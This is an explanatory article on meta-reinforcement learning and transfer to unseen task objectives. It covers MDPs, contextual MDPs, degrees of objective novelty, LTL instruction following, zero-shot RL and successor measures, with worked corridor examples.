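# Meta-learning and transfer to unseen task objectives

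## Policies, tasks and meta-learning

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses its experience of many tasks to learn new ones more quickly. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), researchers train an agent on a family of related tasks, then give it a new one and measure how well it does after a few attempts. The new task may differ in how the world behaves, as when a robot moves from a dry floor to a wet one, or it may set a different goal in the same world. Transfer to an unseen task objective is the second case, where the agent has to pursue a goal that no training task rewarded.

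### The Markov decision process

RL research usually describes such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines an MDP as having seven parts, which a small example can illustrate. A robot is in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts on square 3, and there is a charging point on square 5.

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states: the five squares.
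- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: step left, step right.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the transition probabilities, or dynamics. A step right from square 3 leads to square 4 with probability 1, and a step into an end wall leaves the robot where it is.
- $P_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The robot always starts on square 3.
- $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward function: 1 for the step that reaches the charging point, 0 for every other step.
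- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let it be 0.9.
- $T$ is the horizon, the longest an episode (one attempt) can last. Here it is twenty steps, and an episode also stops at the first reward.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern work it is usually a neural network. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. Under the policy "always step right", the robot reaches the charging point on its second step, so the return is $0.9^1 \times 1 = 0.9$. The value of square 4 is 1, of square 3 it is 0.9, and of square 2 it is 0.81, because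 each extra step multiplies the value by $\gamma$. This is a simple instance of the Bellman equation, which underlies much of RL. It states that the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

Values give a way to rank policies. Jeen's (2025) Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a definition in which one policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. By that definition, "always right" is better than "always left" in the corridor. If the charging point moves to square 1, the ranking reverses, although each step still leads to the same square as before. A policy is good or bad only relative to a reward function, so an agent that has learned only "go right" has learned nothing useful for the new goal. An agent that has also learned how the corridor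 works is in a better position, provided it can find out where the charging point now is.

### A task is an environment plus an objective

Like the corridor, an MDP divides naturally into an environment and an objective. The states, actions, starting states and transitions make up the environment, and the reward function expresses the objective. A task is one environment together with one objective.

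Researchers describe many tasks at once with the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. It is a function that takes a context $c$ and returns an MDP. All the resulting MDPs share their states and actions, while the transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on $c$. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or device. Keeping the context outside the state makes the model more compact. Since a visitor's age does not change during a visit, including it in the state would create several chains of states with no transitions between them.

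What goes into the context? In one formulation, by Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, it can hold parameters that influence the dynamics and parameters that modify the reward. Separating these gives the pair $(c_d, c_r)$, with $c_d$ for the dynamics and $c_r$ for the reward:

$$\mathcal{M}(c_d, c_r) = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_{c_d}, P_0, R_{c_r}, \gamma, T \rangle$$

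In the corridor, let $c_d$ be the probability that a step fails and leaves the robot in place, and let $c_r$ be the square with the charging point. The original task is $(c_d, c_r) = (0, 5)$. The task $(0.2, 5)$ has a slippery floor but the same objective, so "always right" is still the best policy, though its value on square 3 falls from 0.90 to about 0.86. The task $(0, 1)$ has the original floor but a new objective, and "always right" earns nothing. Other parameters can be divided in the same way. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a goal location, the layout of a maze and the physical properties of the environment as possible contexts. The first belongs in $c_r$ and the other two in $c_d$.

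Much of the literature varies either the dynamics or the reward, but not both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) varies only the dynamics and holds the reward constant, while *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers MDPs that differ only in their reward function. Hallak and colleagues allow both to vary in their definition, but assume a common reward for their algorithms to keep the writing simple. A result about "contextual RL" may therefore be irrelevant to new objectives.

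A separate choice is whether the agent sees the context. Chapman and colleagues assume that it does, and their policies take $c$ as an input. In meta-RL it normally does not. A two-action example in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much this matters. The state is the same in both contexts, the context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 exactly when they differ. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent neither sees the context nor has memory, every policy averages 0.5. An agent with memory can identify the context from one action and its reward.

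The word "task" itself causes a good deal of confusion. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, uses it in multi-task RL for an entire MDP, dynamics and reward together, which matches the definition above. Many papers mean something else:

- For Jeen, a reward function on its own defines a task, so the same task can turn up in several environments.
- In supervised meta-learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and takes no actions, a task is a fixed dataset, as Beck and colleagues point out. Telling cats from dogs is one task and telling cats from horses is another.

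A claim that a method "generalises to unseen tasks" therefore says little until one knows which part of the MDP was new.

### Two nested loops

An RL algorithm is itself a function. Data go in (states, actions and rewards from past episodes) and a policy comes out. People usually design that function by hand. In meta-RL, as Beck and colleagues define it, a machine-learning procedure learns all or part of it. The learned function is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the meta-parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training then runs as one loop inside another:

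1. Draw a task $\mathcal{M}^i$ from a distribution over tasks, $p(\mathcal{M})$.
2. Run the inner loop. The agent plays a series of episodes in that one task, and $f_\theta$ turns the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered so far into policy parameters $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. This is adaptation.
3. Record the returns that the adapted policies earn.
4. Run the outer loop. After such trials on a number of tasks, change $\theta$ so that the recorded returns go up, and go back to the first step.

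Depending on the design, $\theta$ can be the starting weights from which the inner loop takes ordinary gradient steps, as in the algorithm MAML, or the weights of a network with memory, as in RL². In RL², adapting to a task changes only the contents of the memory.

The procedure above is meta-training, and meta-testing follows it on tasks held out from training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) formalises a scheme in which the meta-parameters stay frozen, the inner loop gets $K$ episodes on each held-out task, and the adapted policy then plays further episodes without more adaptation. The return from those last episodes is the score. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that two reward functions may encode different aims, so rescaling them to a common range does not make their returns comparable. This problem is especially relevant to new objectives, and it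 leads them to conclude that generalisation cannot be quantified this way. That seems too strong for tasks with a clear finish, where the success rate is a usable common measure, but a simple average of returns over different objectives should be treated with caution.

The examples that introduce the field include both new environments and new objectives. Beck and colleagues open with a robot chef that trains in many kitchens and must then adapt to a customer's own, where the pots and spices are kept in different places. The objective is still to cook, so it is mostly the environment that changes. In their toy example, only the goal changes between tasks. An agent on a flat plane must reach an unknown point on a circle around its starting position.

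### The meta-RL objective

What the outer loop maximises is an expectation over tasks. In a slightly simpler notation than that of Beck and colleagues, it reads

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}^i} \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M}^i, f_\theta} \Big[ \sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_h) \Big]$$

The outer expectation averages over tasks $\mathcal{M}^i$ drawn from $p(\mathcal{M})$. The inner expectation averages over the data $\mathcal{D}$ that the agent collects in that task using policies produced by $f_\theta$. A trial consists of $H$ episodes, $\tau_h$ is episode number $h$, and $G(\tau_h)$ is its discounted return. The "shot" $K$ is the number of episodes at the start of a trial that do not count towards the total. With $K = 0$ every episode counts, while a larger $K$ lets the agent explore first without low returns reducing the total.

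In the corridor, suppose the charging point is on square 1 or square 5 with equal probability, the agent is not told which, and a trial has two episodes. "Always right" averages 0.45 per episode, because it succeeds in half of the tasks. A policy with memory can walk right first and, if it gets no reward on square 5, turn round and walk to square 1. In its first episode it earns 0.9 if the charging point is on square 5 and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ if it is on square 1. In its second episode it knows where to go and earns 0.9 either way. With $K = 1$ its score is 0.9, as high as that of an agent that knew the goal from the start. With $K = 0$ it is about 1.65 over the two episodes, against 1.80 for the informed agent. The gap of 0.15 is the average reward lost while finding the goal. An agent loses some reward this way in nearly every new task whose context is hidden. Hallak and colleagues noted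 that, as a result, the total shortfall in their setting against an agent that knows the context grows in proportion to the number of episodes, since each may bring a new context.

Two features of the formula matter for unseen objectives. First, the agent has to receive its rewards as an input. In ordinary RL, the reward is used to train the policy, and the finished policy takes only the state as input. In meta-RL, the rewards are evidence about which objective is in force, so the agent's observation at each step includes the previous action and reward. Second, tasks to which $p(\mathcal{M})$ gives zero probability contribute nothing to the expectation, so the outer loop does not directly train $f_\theta$ to handle them. Beck and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of the approach. Meta-training takes much more data than ordinary training, and because it fits the learning procedure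 itself to the training tasks, that procedure may work less well on others.

### Multi-task learning, transfer learning and fine-tuning

Several neighbouring methods also train on one thing in order to do well at another, and papers often blur the names.

Multi-task learning trains one model on a fixed set of tasks and, in the strict sense that Hoppmann and Scholz use, tests it on those same tasks. Beck and colleagues add that in RL, a multi-task agent is told which task it faces, whereas a meta-RL agent has to infer it. If the task label is an arbitrary number, a new number gives the policy no information about the task, and learning from data at test time may be the only way to adapt.

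Transfer learning trains a model on a source task and reuses what it has learned on a target task, usually by fine-tuning, which continues training on data from the target task. For example, a robot chef might train in one kitchen and then continue training in the customer's. Meta-learning optimises for this later adaptation, which the source training does not, because its outer loop scores the results of adaptation.

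Large pre-trained models fall between these categories. Hoppmann and Scholz argue that they are trained as in transfer learning, without an outer loop, but that their later adaptation to many different tasks looks just like meta-testing. Good performance on a new task after a few examples therefore does not prove that a model was trained to adapt.

### From "learning to learn" to deep meta-RL

Meta-learning is decades older than the current methods. In his 1987 diploma thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber described programs that evolve by methods that themselves evolve. In 1991, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to learn the rule that changes the connections in a neural network. During the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group applied the idea to RL, using policies written in a programming language that included instructions for modifying the policy itself. Those agents learned during one long trial, with no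 distribution of tasks to train on. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, A. S. Younger and P. R. Conwell trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to learn quadratic functions by itself. The trained network learned them much faster than the standard training method for neural networks did.

Deep learning then brought larger networks and the computing power to train them on many tasks. In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. applied the recurrent approach to RL, in the method now known as RL². In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced MAML, which keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and learns only the initial parameters. Most of the meta-RL literature that Beck et al. surveyed dates from after 2016.

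## What counts as an unseen objective

Nearly every paper in this literature tests its agents on "unseen" tasks, but these tasks vary widely in how new they are. A robot arm trained to reach 50 points on a table might be tested on a 51st point, while an arm trained only to push blocks might be tested on opening a window. Success on the first test is weak evidence that an agent would succeed on the second, so it helps to sort unseen objectives by how much they differ from the training objectives.

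### Four degrees of novelty

The least novel kind of unseen objective is a new value inside the training support. For example, a simulated robot might train on target running speeds between 1 and 2 metres per second, then face a target of 1.37 that never came up in training. In the easiest setting of *Meta-World*, a robot-arm benchmark by Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), the agent trains on 50 random object and goal positions and faces 50 others at test time. A test objective belongs to this category if the training distribution could have produced its reward parameters $c_r$.

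If the researcher asks for 3 metres per second instead, the objective is still in the same family because the reward formula has not changed, but it lies outside the support because at least one number in the formula is out of range. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this extrapolation in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and expect it to be easier when training covered a wide range, even if the test value is still outside that range.

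An objective can be a new combination of known parts without containing any new values. For example, a warehouse robot may have practised carrying a crate and standing in region A, but never both at once. Each part is within the training support, but the combination is not. Kirk and colleagues define this case by the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest region without dents that contains them all), but their own example does not fit that definition. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. They count friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 as a new combination. However, the hull is a triangle in which the two values add up to at least 1.5, so it excludes their example, where they add up to 1. Checking each parameter against its own training range, and then checking the combination, classifies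 the example as they intend.

The largest step is to a new kind of task, one whose reward can't be produced by changing the numbers in any training task's reward. Yu and colleagues contrast "reach puck" with "open window". Moving the puck produces endless variants of the reaching task, but none of them involves opening a window. They add that an agent has little hope of quickly learning to open a door if its training never involved doors.

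That last test depends on how the rewards are parametrised. In ColorGrid, a toy world used in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), each grid cell has its own reward, and $c_r$ is the list of those rewards. Any objective that depends only on the agent's cell is therefore another setting of the same list, even if it requires strange behaviour. Tasks can also be hard to tell apart in practice, and Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look like nearly the same task for some starting positions. A claim about a "new kind of task" should therefore come with the parametrisation it relies on.

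### Policies given unseen combinations of instructions

Temporal logic is useful for testing new combinations because a formula shows exactly which parts it contains. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds instructions from propositions, such as "the robot is carrying a crate", which are true or false in each state. Operators such as $\wedge$ (and), $\neg$ (not), $\mathsf{F}$ (eventually) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until) join them. The formula $\mathsf{F}(\text{crate} \wedge \text{region A})$ requires the robot to be carrying a crate in region A at some point.

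In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulated warehouse with crates, vases and three marked regions. In one experiment, the training instructions joined at most two propositions with "and", while the test instructions joined three. Their method, StructLTL, first converts an instruction into an automaton, a diagram of the stages in completing it. It then extracts from the automaton a sequence of steps, each with one formula for what to bring about and another for what to avoid. A network learns a vector for each proposition and adds the vectors of those joined by "and", so a conjunction of three propositions is a new sum of vectors it has already learned. The older method DeepLTL instead learns a separate vector for each possible set of true propositions, and GenZ-LTL handles one subgoal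 at a time.

Each success rate below is an average over ten training runs, with 512 episodes per run. The GenZ-LTL column shows results for a variant without the method's usual simplified observations, which do not work in the warehouse.

| Unseen instruction | StructLTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in region A with a crate and a vase | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The same in region B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
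| The same at the door | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Bring both to region A and put both down there | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| The same in region B | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| The same at the door | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

This is good evidence that a policy can carry out combinations it never practised, though the margins are less certain than the averages suggest. For the last instruction, the 95% intervals for StructLTL (0.56 to 0.93) and the GenZ-LTL variant (0.23 to 0.68) overlap. The paper's main results are weaker evidence because their training curriculum already includes conjunctions of three. In a further test, Jackermeier and colleagues trained on sequences of at most two steps and tested on sequences of up to twelve. StructLTL kept a high success rate and beat the other methods. Those instructions are new combinations, and their length is also outside the training range.

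Some unseen objectives are only partly new. GenZ-LTL, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), splits any formula into subgoals of the form "reach this while avoiding that" and is trained on subgoals sampled from all the possible ones. A formula that is new at test time is therefore still made up of subgoals from the set used in training. This works well as long as the subgoals do not interfere with each other.

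GenZ-LTL fails when subgoals interfere with each other. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six LTL methods under one protocol, which included a test with two one-way conveyor belts. Both belts pass the early subgoals in the same order, but the last subgoal can be reached from only one of them, and the agent has to choose a belt at its first step. GenZ-LTL succeeded 50% of the time, the same rate as always taking the same belt. Most of the methods that receive the whole instruction kept high success rates with as many as 32 subgoals.

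Much of the remaining transfer comes from structure that people built in. In its standard form, GenZ-LTL uses a hand-written function to replace colour-specific sensor readings with generic readings for the zone to reach and the zones to avoid. "Reach green, avoid blue" then produces the same kind of input as "reach red, avoid yellow". On the robot-arm tasks in the *Jaxolotl* comparison, success was 100% with this function and 45% without it. All the methods also assume a correct labelling function, which maps each state to the propositions that hold in it. A robot with a camera would have to learn this labelling function.

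### Is novelty in the reward or in the behaviour?

All four tests so far compare reward parameters, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. The earlier five-square corridor is an example, with the charging point on square 5 and a discount factor of 0.9.

Multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies every return by 10 but keeps the ranking of policies the same, so "always step right" is still the best policy. Flipping the sign, so that reaching the charging point earns −1, makes staying away from square 5 the best policy. If we measure the difference between reward functions by the change in the numbers, the rescaled reward is 9 away from the original and the flipped one only 2 away, so the rescaled reward looks more novel even though only the flipped one changes the best policy.

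Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, count it as zero once the episode has ended, and add a term to each reward:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the discounted sum of an episode's rewards, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $\Phi(s)$ of the next step. The only extra term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be the number of the square. Stepping from square 3 to 4 now gives a reward of $0.9 \times 4 - 3 = 0.6$, and stepping onto the charging point gives $1 - 4 = -3$. The return of "always right" is $0.6 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -2.1$, which is the old 0.9 minus 3. Every other policy's return also falls by exactly 3, so the best policy is unchanged, even though the charging point now seems to carry a penalty.

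The opposite can happen too. If the robot has trained with the charging point on squares 1 and 5, then square 4 is a new goal, but "always right" already reaches it.

These cases suggest measuring an objective's novelty by the behaviour its rewards require. A practical test is to score the best policy for each training objective on the new one. If any of these policies comes close to the best possible return, the new objective requires no new behaviour. But the comparison has to cover every environment the agent will be tested in. For example, "reach square 5" and "reach the right-hand wall" require the same behaviour in this corridor but different behaviour in a longer one.

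Experiment reports should still list reward novelty separately, since many agents receive rewards as input. Yu and colleagues warn that differences in reward scale or structure can make tasks with the same optimal policy appear completely distinct to a learning algorithm. A meta-RL agent that has always received a reward of 1 at the goal may respond incorrectly to a reward of 10 or $-3$, even though it already has the behaviour it needs.

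### How the objective reaches the agent

Whether a rescaled reward matters depends on how the agent learns what to do. An agent given a picture of the goal, for example, may never see the reward. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies between tasks, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to solve them all. There are at least six ways to provide this indication, and "the agent generalises to new objectives" means something different for each.

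| Channel | What the agent or method receives | What success on a new objective shows |
|---|---|---|
| Goal state | One state to reach | The agent can get to places it did not practise reaching |
| Language or formula | A description | The agent can link familiar words or symbols to states and act on a new arrangement of them |
| Reward function | A rule that scores any state | The method can turn a new scoring rule into behaviour |
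| Reward-labelled data | Example states with their rewards | The method can infer the rule from examples and has a suitable policy ready |
| Demonstrations | A record of an expert's behaviour | The method can reproduce behaviour it has not practised |
| Rewards met while acting | Nothing in advance | The agent can search for the objective, recognise it and then pursue it |

The channels also differ in what they can express. A single goal state cannot convey "patrol between A and B". Language can, but natural-language instructions can be ambiguous, as Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecRLBench*. An agent that fails may have misunderstood the instruction or been unable to carry it out, and the success rate does not distinguish between the two. A formula removes the ambiguity but requires the labelling function described above.

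The same test set can support different claims. In the easiest Meta-World setting, the agent can't observe the goal position and has to find it through rewards. If Yu and colleagues had included the goal position in the observations, the same 50 held-out positions would have tested whether the agent could reach a known goal, with no need to infer it.

Some models let the objective be specified through several channels. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes a family of pre-trained models in which a vector $z$ selects the policy and a learned function $B$ maps each state to a vector. For reward-labelled states, $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r(s_i) B(s_i)$. For a goal state, $z = B(s)$. For a demonstration, $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i B(s_i)$. The last two are special cases of the first, in which the goal, or every state in the demonstration, has a reward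 of 1. Averaging over states discards their order, so two demonstrations that visit the same states in a different sequence produce the same $z$.

### Why "zero-shot RL" is a misleading name

For Kirk and colleagues, zero-shot generalisation rules out both further training on the test tasks and any data from them. The LTL papers use "zero-shot" for an agent that receives a new instruction and carries it out without practice. "Zero-shot RL" usually means something else. The method learns a family of policies without rewards and then receives a dataset in which each state has a reward for the new objective. It fits $z$ to those labels, typically by least squares:

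$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a learned vector of features of the state, and $z^*$ selects the policy to run. Jeen defines the field by "zero practice shots", which is accurate in that the agent makes no attempts at the new task and the networks are not trained further. However, the method still uses information about the objective. Grigsby and colleagues say that zero-shot RL is, by design, unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense of doing well on the first attempt with no prior data.

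How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. If the reward function is a short program, a computer can score thousands of stored states with very little computation. If each label needs a person's judgement or a physical measurement, collecting them may be the hardest part of the job. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by having the agent gather its own rewards during deployment. On standard simulated control tasks, the agent needed only a handful of episodes to identify the objective. A meta-RL agent works under the same conditions, so the two can be compared.

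### The limits of transfer without structure or information

Every channel in the table supplies some information about the objective, if only through the rewards themselves. A simple argument shows what happens without any:

1. A designer draws the reward of each state independently, from a distribution with mean zero.
2. Nothing reveals these rewards to the agent before its first attempt is over: no instruction, no data, and no rewards along the way.
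3. The agent's choice of where to go is therefore statistically independent of the rewards it will find there.
4. So the expected reward at each step is zero, whatever the policy, and so is the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_s \Pr(s_t = s)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s)] = 0$$

No amount of meta-training changes this. A policy may do well on some draws, but it does equally badly on others.

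The second premise matters most. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth $+1$ or $-1$ per step with equal probability, and the agent sees its reward immediately. It can stay after a $+1$ and change rooms after a $-1$. Its first step earns 0 on average and its second earns 0.5, because half the time it is staying in a room it knows is worth $+1$. This strategy works only because each room's reward stays the same from one step to the next, which is already a form of structure.

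Independence starts to matter once rewards are visible, because it means that a reward in one place gives no clue about rewards elsewhere. If there are 80 equally likely goals and the agent can only check them one by one, it is equally likely to find the right one on any check. The average for $n$ goals is therefore $(1 + 2 + \dots + n)/n = (n+1)/2$ checks, or 40.5 for 80 goals, and no search order does better. But if each check also shows whether the goal is further left or right, seven checks are always enough, and an instruction that names the goal reduces the search to one check.

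Training teaches the agent which structure to expect, which can help or mislead it. An agent whose training goals were all among the first 40 will sensibly search those first. It then needs 20.5 checks on average if the new goal is among them, but 60.5 if the goal is among the other 40, which is worse than the 40.5 it would need with no expectation. When both halves are equally likely, the average is also 40.5, so training doesn't reduce the number of checks.

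Real objectives are not drawn this way. Rewards in neighbouring states tend to be similar, and the things people want from a robot have much in common, so the argument does not predict that transfer will fail. It does imply that any successful transfer depends on either structure that the tasks share or information about the objective, and that a convincing report should identify this source. For StructLTL, the sources are the formula, the labelling function and training that covered every proposition.

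### Measuring success on a new objective

The most common measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent meets a fixed criterion. It is easy to compare across objectives but ignores how the agent succeeded. In a navigation task from the StructLTL paper, StructLTL succeeded in 93% of episodes and the standard GenZ-LTL in 92%, but StructLTL took 222 steps on average and GenZ-LTL took 179. A success rate also needs a baseline. An agent that did not know which conveyor belt was right would score 50%, so the 50% on that task does not show partial competence.

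Normalised return rescales the return so that different objectives share a scale, often with a random policy at 0 and an expert at 1:

$$\frac{G - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

A weak "expert" reference inflates every normalised score. Jeen normalises some results against an offline-RL baseline, so a score of 1 there means only parity with that baseline. The averaging method also matters. Jeen reports the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. If two of eight tasks score 0 and the other six score 0.9, the ordinary mean is 0.675, but the interquartile mean is 0.9 because it excludes both complete failures. For this reason, the *Jaxolotl* protocol uses the ordinary mean and also reports each task separately. That is the better choice for work on unseen objectives, since readers often want to know about the failures.

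Regret is the total return that the agent missed over $K$ attempts, $\sum_{k=1}^{K} (G^* - G_k)$, where $G^*$ is the expected return of the best policy for that task. It includes the return lost while the agent finds out what the objective is, which a score taken after unscored practice leaves out. But very different histories can give the same total. If $G^* = 1$, an agent that earns 0 on five attempts and 1 on the next five has a regret of 5, and so does one that earns 0.5 on all ten and never works out the task. Calculating regret also requires knowing $G^*$, which is rarely possible outside small simulations.

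The train-test gap is the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks. A small gap can result from good generalisation or from a bad policy. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of 0, and they recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance. When training and test objectives use different reward functions, their returns are not comparable, so the gap may be meaningless.

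## How a new objective differs from a new environment

Suppose an RL agent controls a smart thermostat and has learned to keep a residential building at 22°C. If the residents now want 18°C, only the reward function changes, because the building warms and cools as before. If the owner moves the agent to an office building and still wants 22°C, only the building's physics change. Jeen, who gives this example, calls the first case task generalisation and the second dynamics generalisation, using "task" in the narrower sense of a reward function alone. Asking for 18°C in the office building changes both the reward function and the physics. In the notation used earlier, an agent trained on $(c_d, c_r)$ faces $(c_d, c_r')$ in the first case, $(c_d', c_r)$ in the second and $(c_d', c_r')$ in the third.

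Experiments seldom separate these cases cleanly. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing generalisation. The reward varies in 20 of them and the dynamics in 19, but only one varies the dynamics alone and none varies the reward alone. The clearest account of the difference therefore comes from a short piece of mathematics.

### Value is visits times reward

For example, an agent moves along a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, and its discount factor is 0.5. It earns the reward of the square it is on at every step, including the first, and the episode never ends. Its policy is to move right until it reaches C and then stay there.

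Starting from A, the agent spends step 0 in A, step 1 in B and every later step in C. Step $t$ has weight $0.5^t$, so A gets a weight of 1, B gets 0.5, and C gets $0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.5$. These discounted visits, (1, 0.5, 0.5), are the policy's successor measure from A. In general, for a policy $\pi$ and a finite set of states,

$$M^\pi(s, s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s, \pi)$$

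The value of the policy follows from this in three steps:

1. By definition, the value of $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\big]$.
2. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all states, of the probability of being there times the reward there. So $V^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s'} \Pr(s_t = s')\, R(s')$.
3. Adding up over time first gives

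$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s, s')\, R(s')$$

The value is linear in the reward because the reward function appears only as a multiplier. If the rewards of A, B and C are (0, 0, 1), the value of starting in A is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If the rewards change to (0, 2, 0), the value becomes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which the agent can calculate without taking a step. For the sum of the two reward functions, (0, 2, 1), the value is the sum of the two values, 1.5.

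Definitions differ slightly between authors. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts visits from the present state, as here, while Jeen counts from the next state, which would make the visits from A (0, 1, 1). *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) multiplies the visits by $1 - \gamma$ so that they add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The value is linear in the reward under all three conventions, but their visit numbers are not interchangeable.

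A table of visits is practical only when there are few states. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) points out that both the table and the sum over states are hard to implement when states are continuous or have many dimensions. Successor features and forward-backward representations, which a later section explains, replace the table with learned vectors.

### The best policy does not carry over

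With rewards (0, 2, 0), the old policy, "go to C and stay", has a value of 1. A policy that stops in B has visits (1, 1, 0) from A, so its value is 2. The agent can use the old policy's successor measure to work out how well that policy does on the new objective. It can't use the measure to work out what to do instead, because the old policy's visits contain no information about where a different policy would lead.

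Finding the best policy means taking a maximum over policies:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s, s')\, R(s')$$

Each policy's value is linear in the reward, but the maximum over policies is not. The best value from A is 0.5 for rewards (0, 0, 1) and 2 for rewards (0, 2, 0). For their sum, (0, 2, 1), the best value is 2 rather than 2.5, because the agent cannot both stop in B and go on to C.

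How much this hurts in practice depends on how much the best policy changes. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested agents whose reward function changed every few hundred episodes. When a slight change left the best policy nearly the same, an agent that reused its learned successor features adapted very quickly. In another case, the change altered the best policy, and the features did not transfer at all and were a poor starting point for further learning. Faster learning after a small reward change is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle new objectives in general.

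One remedy is to keep the successor features of several policies and choose among them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, designed their method for the case where the reward changes but the dynamics do not. Another remedy is to learn a one-step model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and to plan with it for each new reward. In the corridor, such a model includes the option of staying in B, even if no policy so far has done so. Successor methods fall between model-based planning and ordinary value learning, according to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They adapt partly to a new reward, but do not compute which states a new policy would visit, as a full model-based method would.

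### A new environment changes the visits

Now suppose someone builds a wall between B and C. The agent follows the same policy, but when it tries to step right from B, it stays there. Its visits from A become (1, 1, 0).

| Corridor | Policy | Visits from A | Value with rewards (0, 0, 1) | Value with rewards (0, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Go to C and stay | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Open | Go to B and stay | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
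| Wall between B and C | Try to go to C | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The old estimates, 0.5 and 1, are now wrong for both reward functions, and rescaling cannot correct them because one is too high and the other too low.

The reason is clearest in matrix form. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under policy $\pi$. Then

$$M^\pi = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$$

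This formula depends on the dynamics but not on the reward. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) concludes that any change in the transitions changes the successor matrix, but this is true only for transitions the policy uses. A barrier that only blocked the move from C back to B would leave the visits above unchanged, because this policy never goes back.

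Comparing the corrections that the two kinds of change require shows how different they are. If the reward changes from $R$ to $R'$, the value changes by

$$V' - V = M^\pi (R' - R)$$

An agent that knows its successor measure and the new reward can calculate this immediately. If the dynamics change from $P_\pi$ to $P'_\pi$ instead, subtracting the two values and rearranging gives

$$V' - V = \gamma M'^\pi (P'_\pi - P_\pi) V$$

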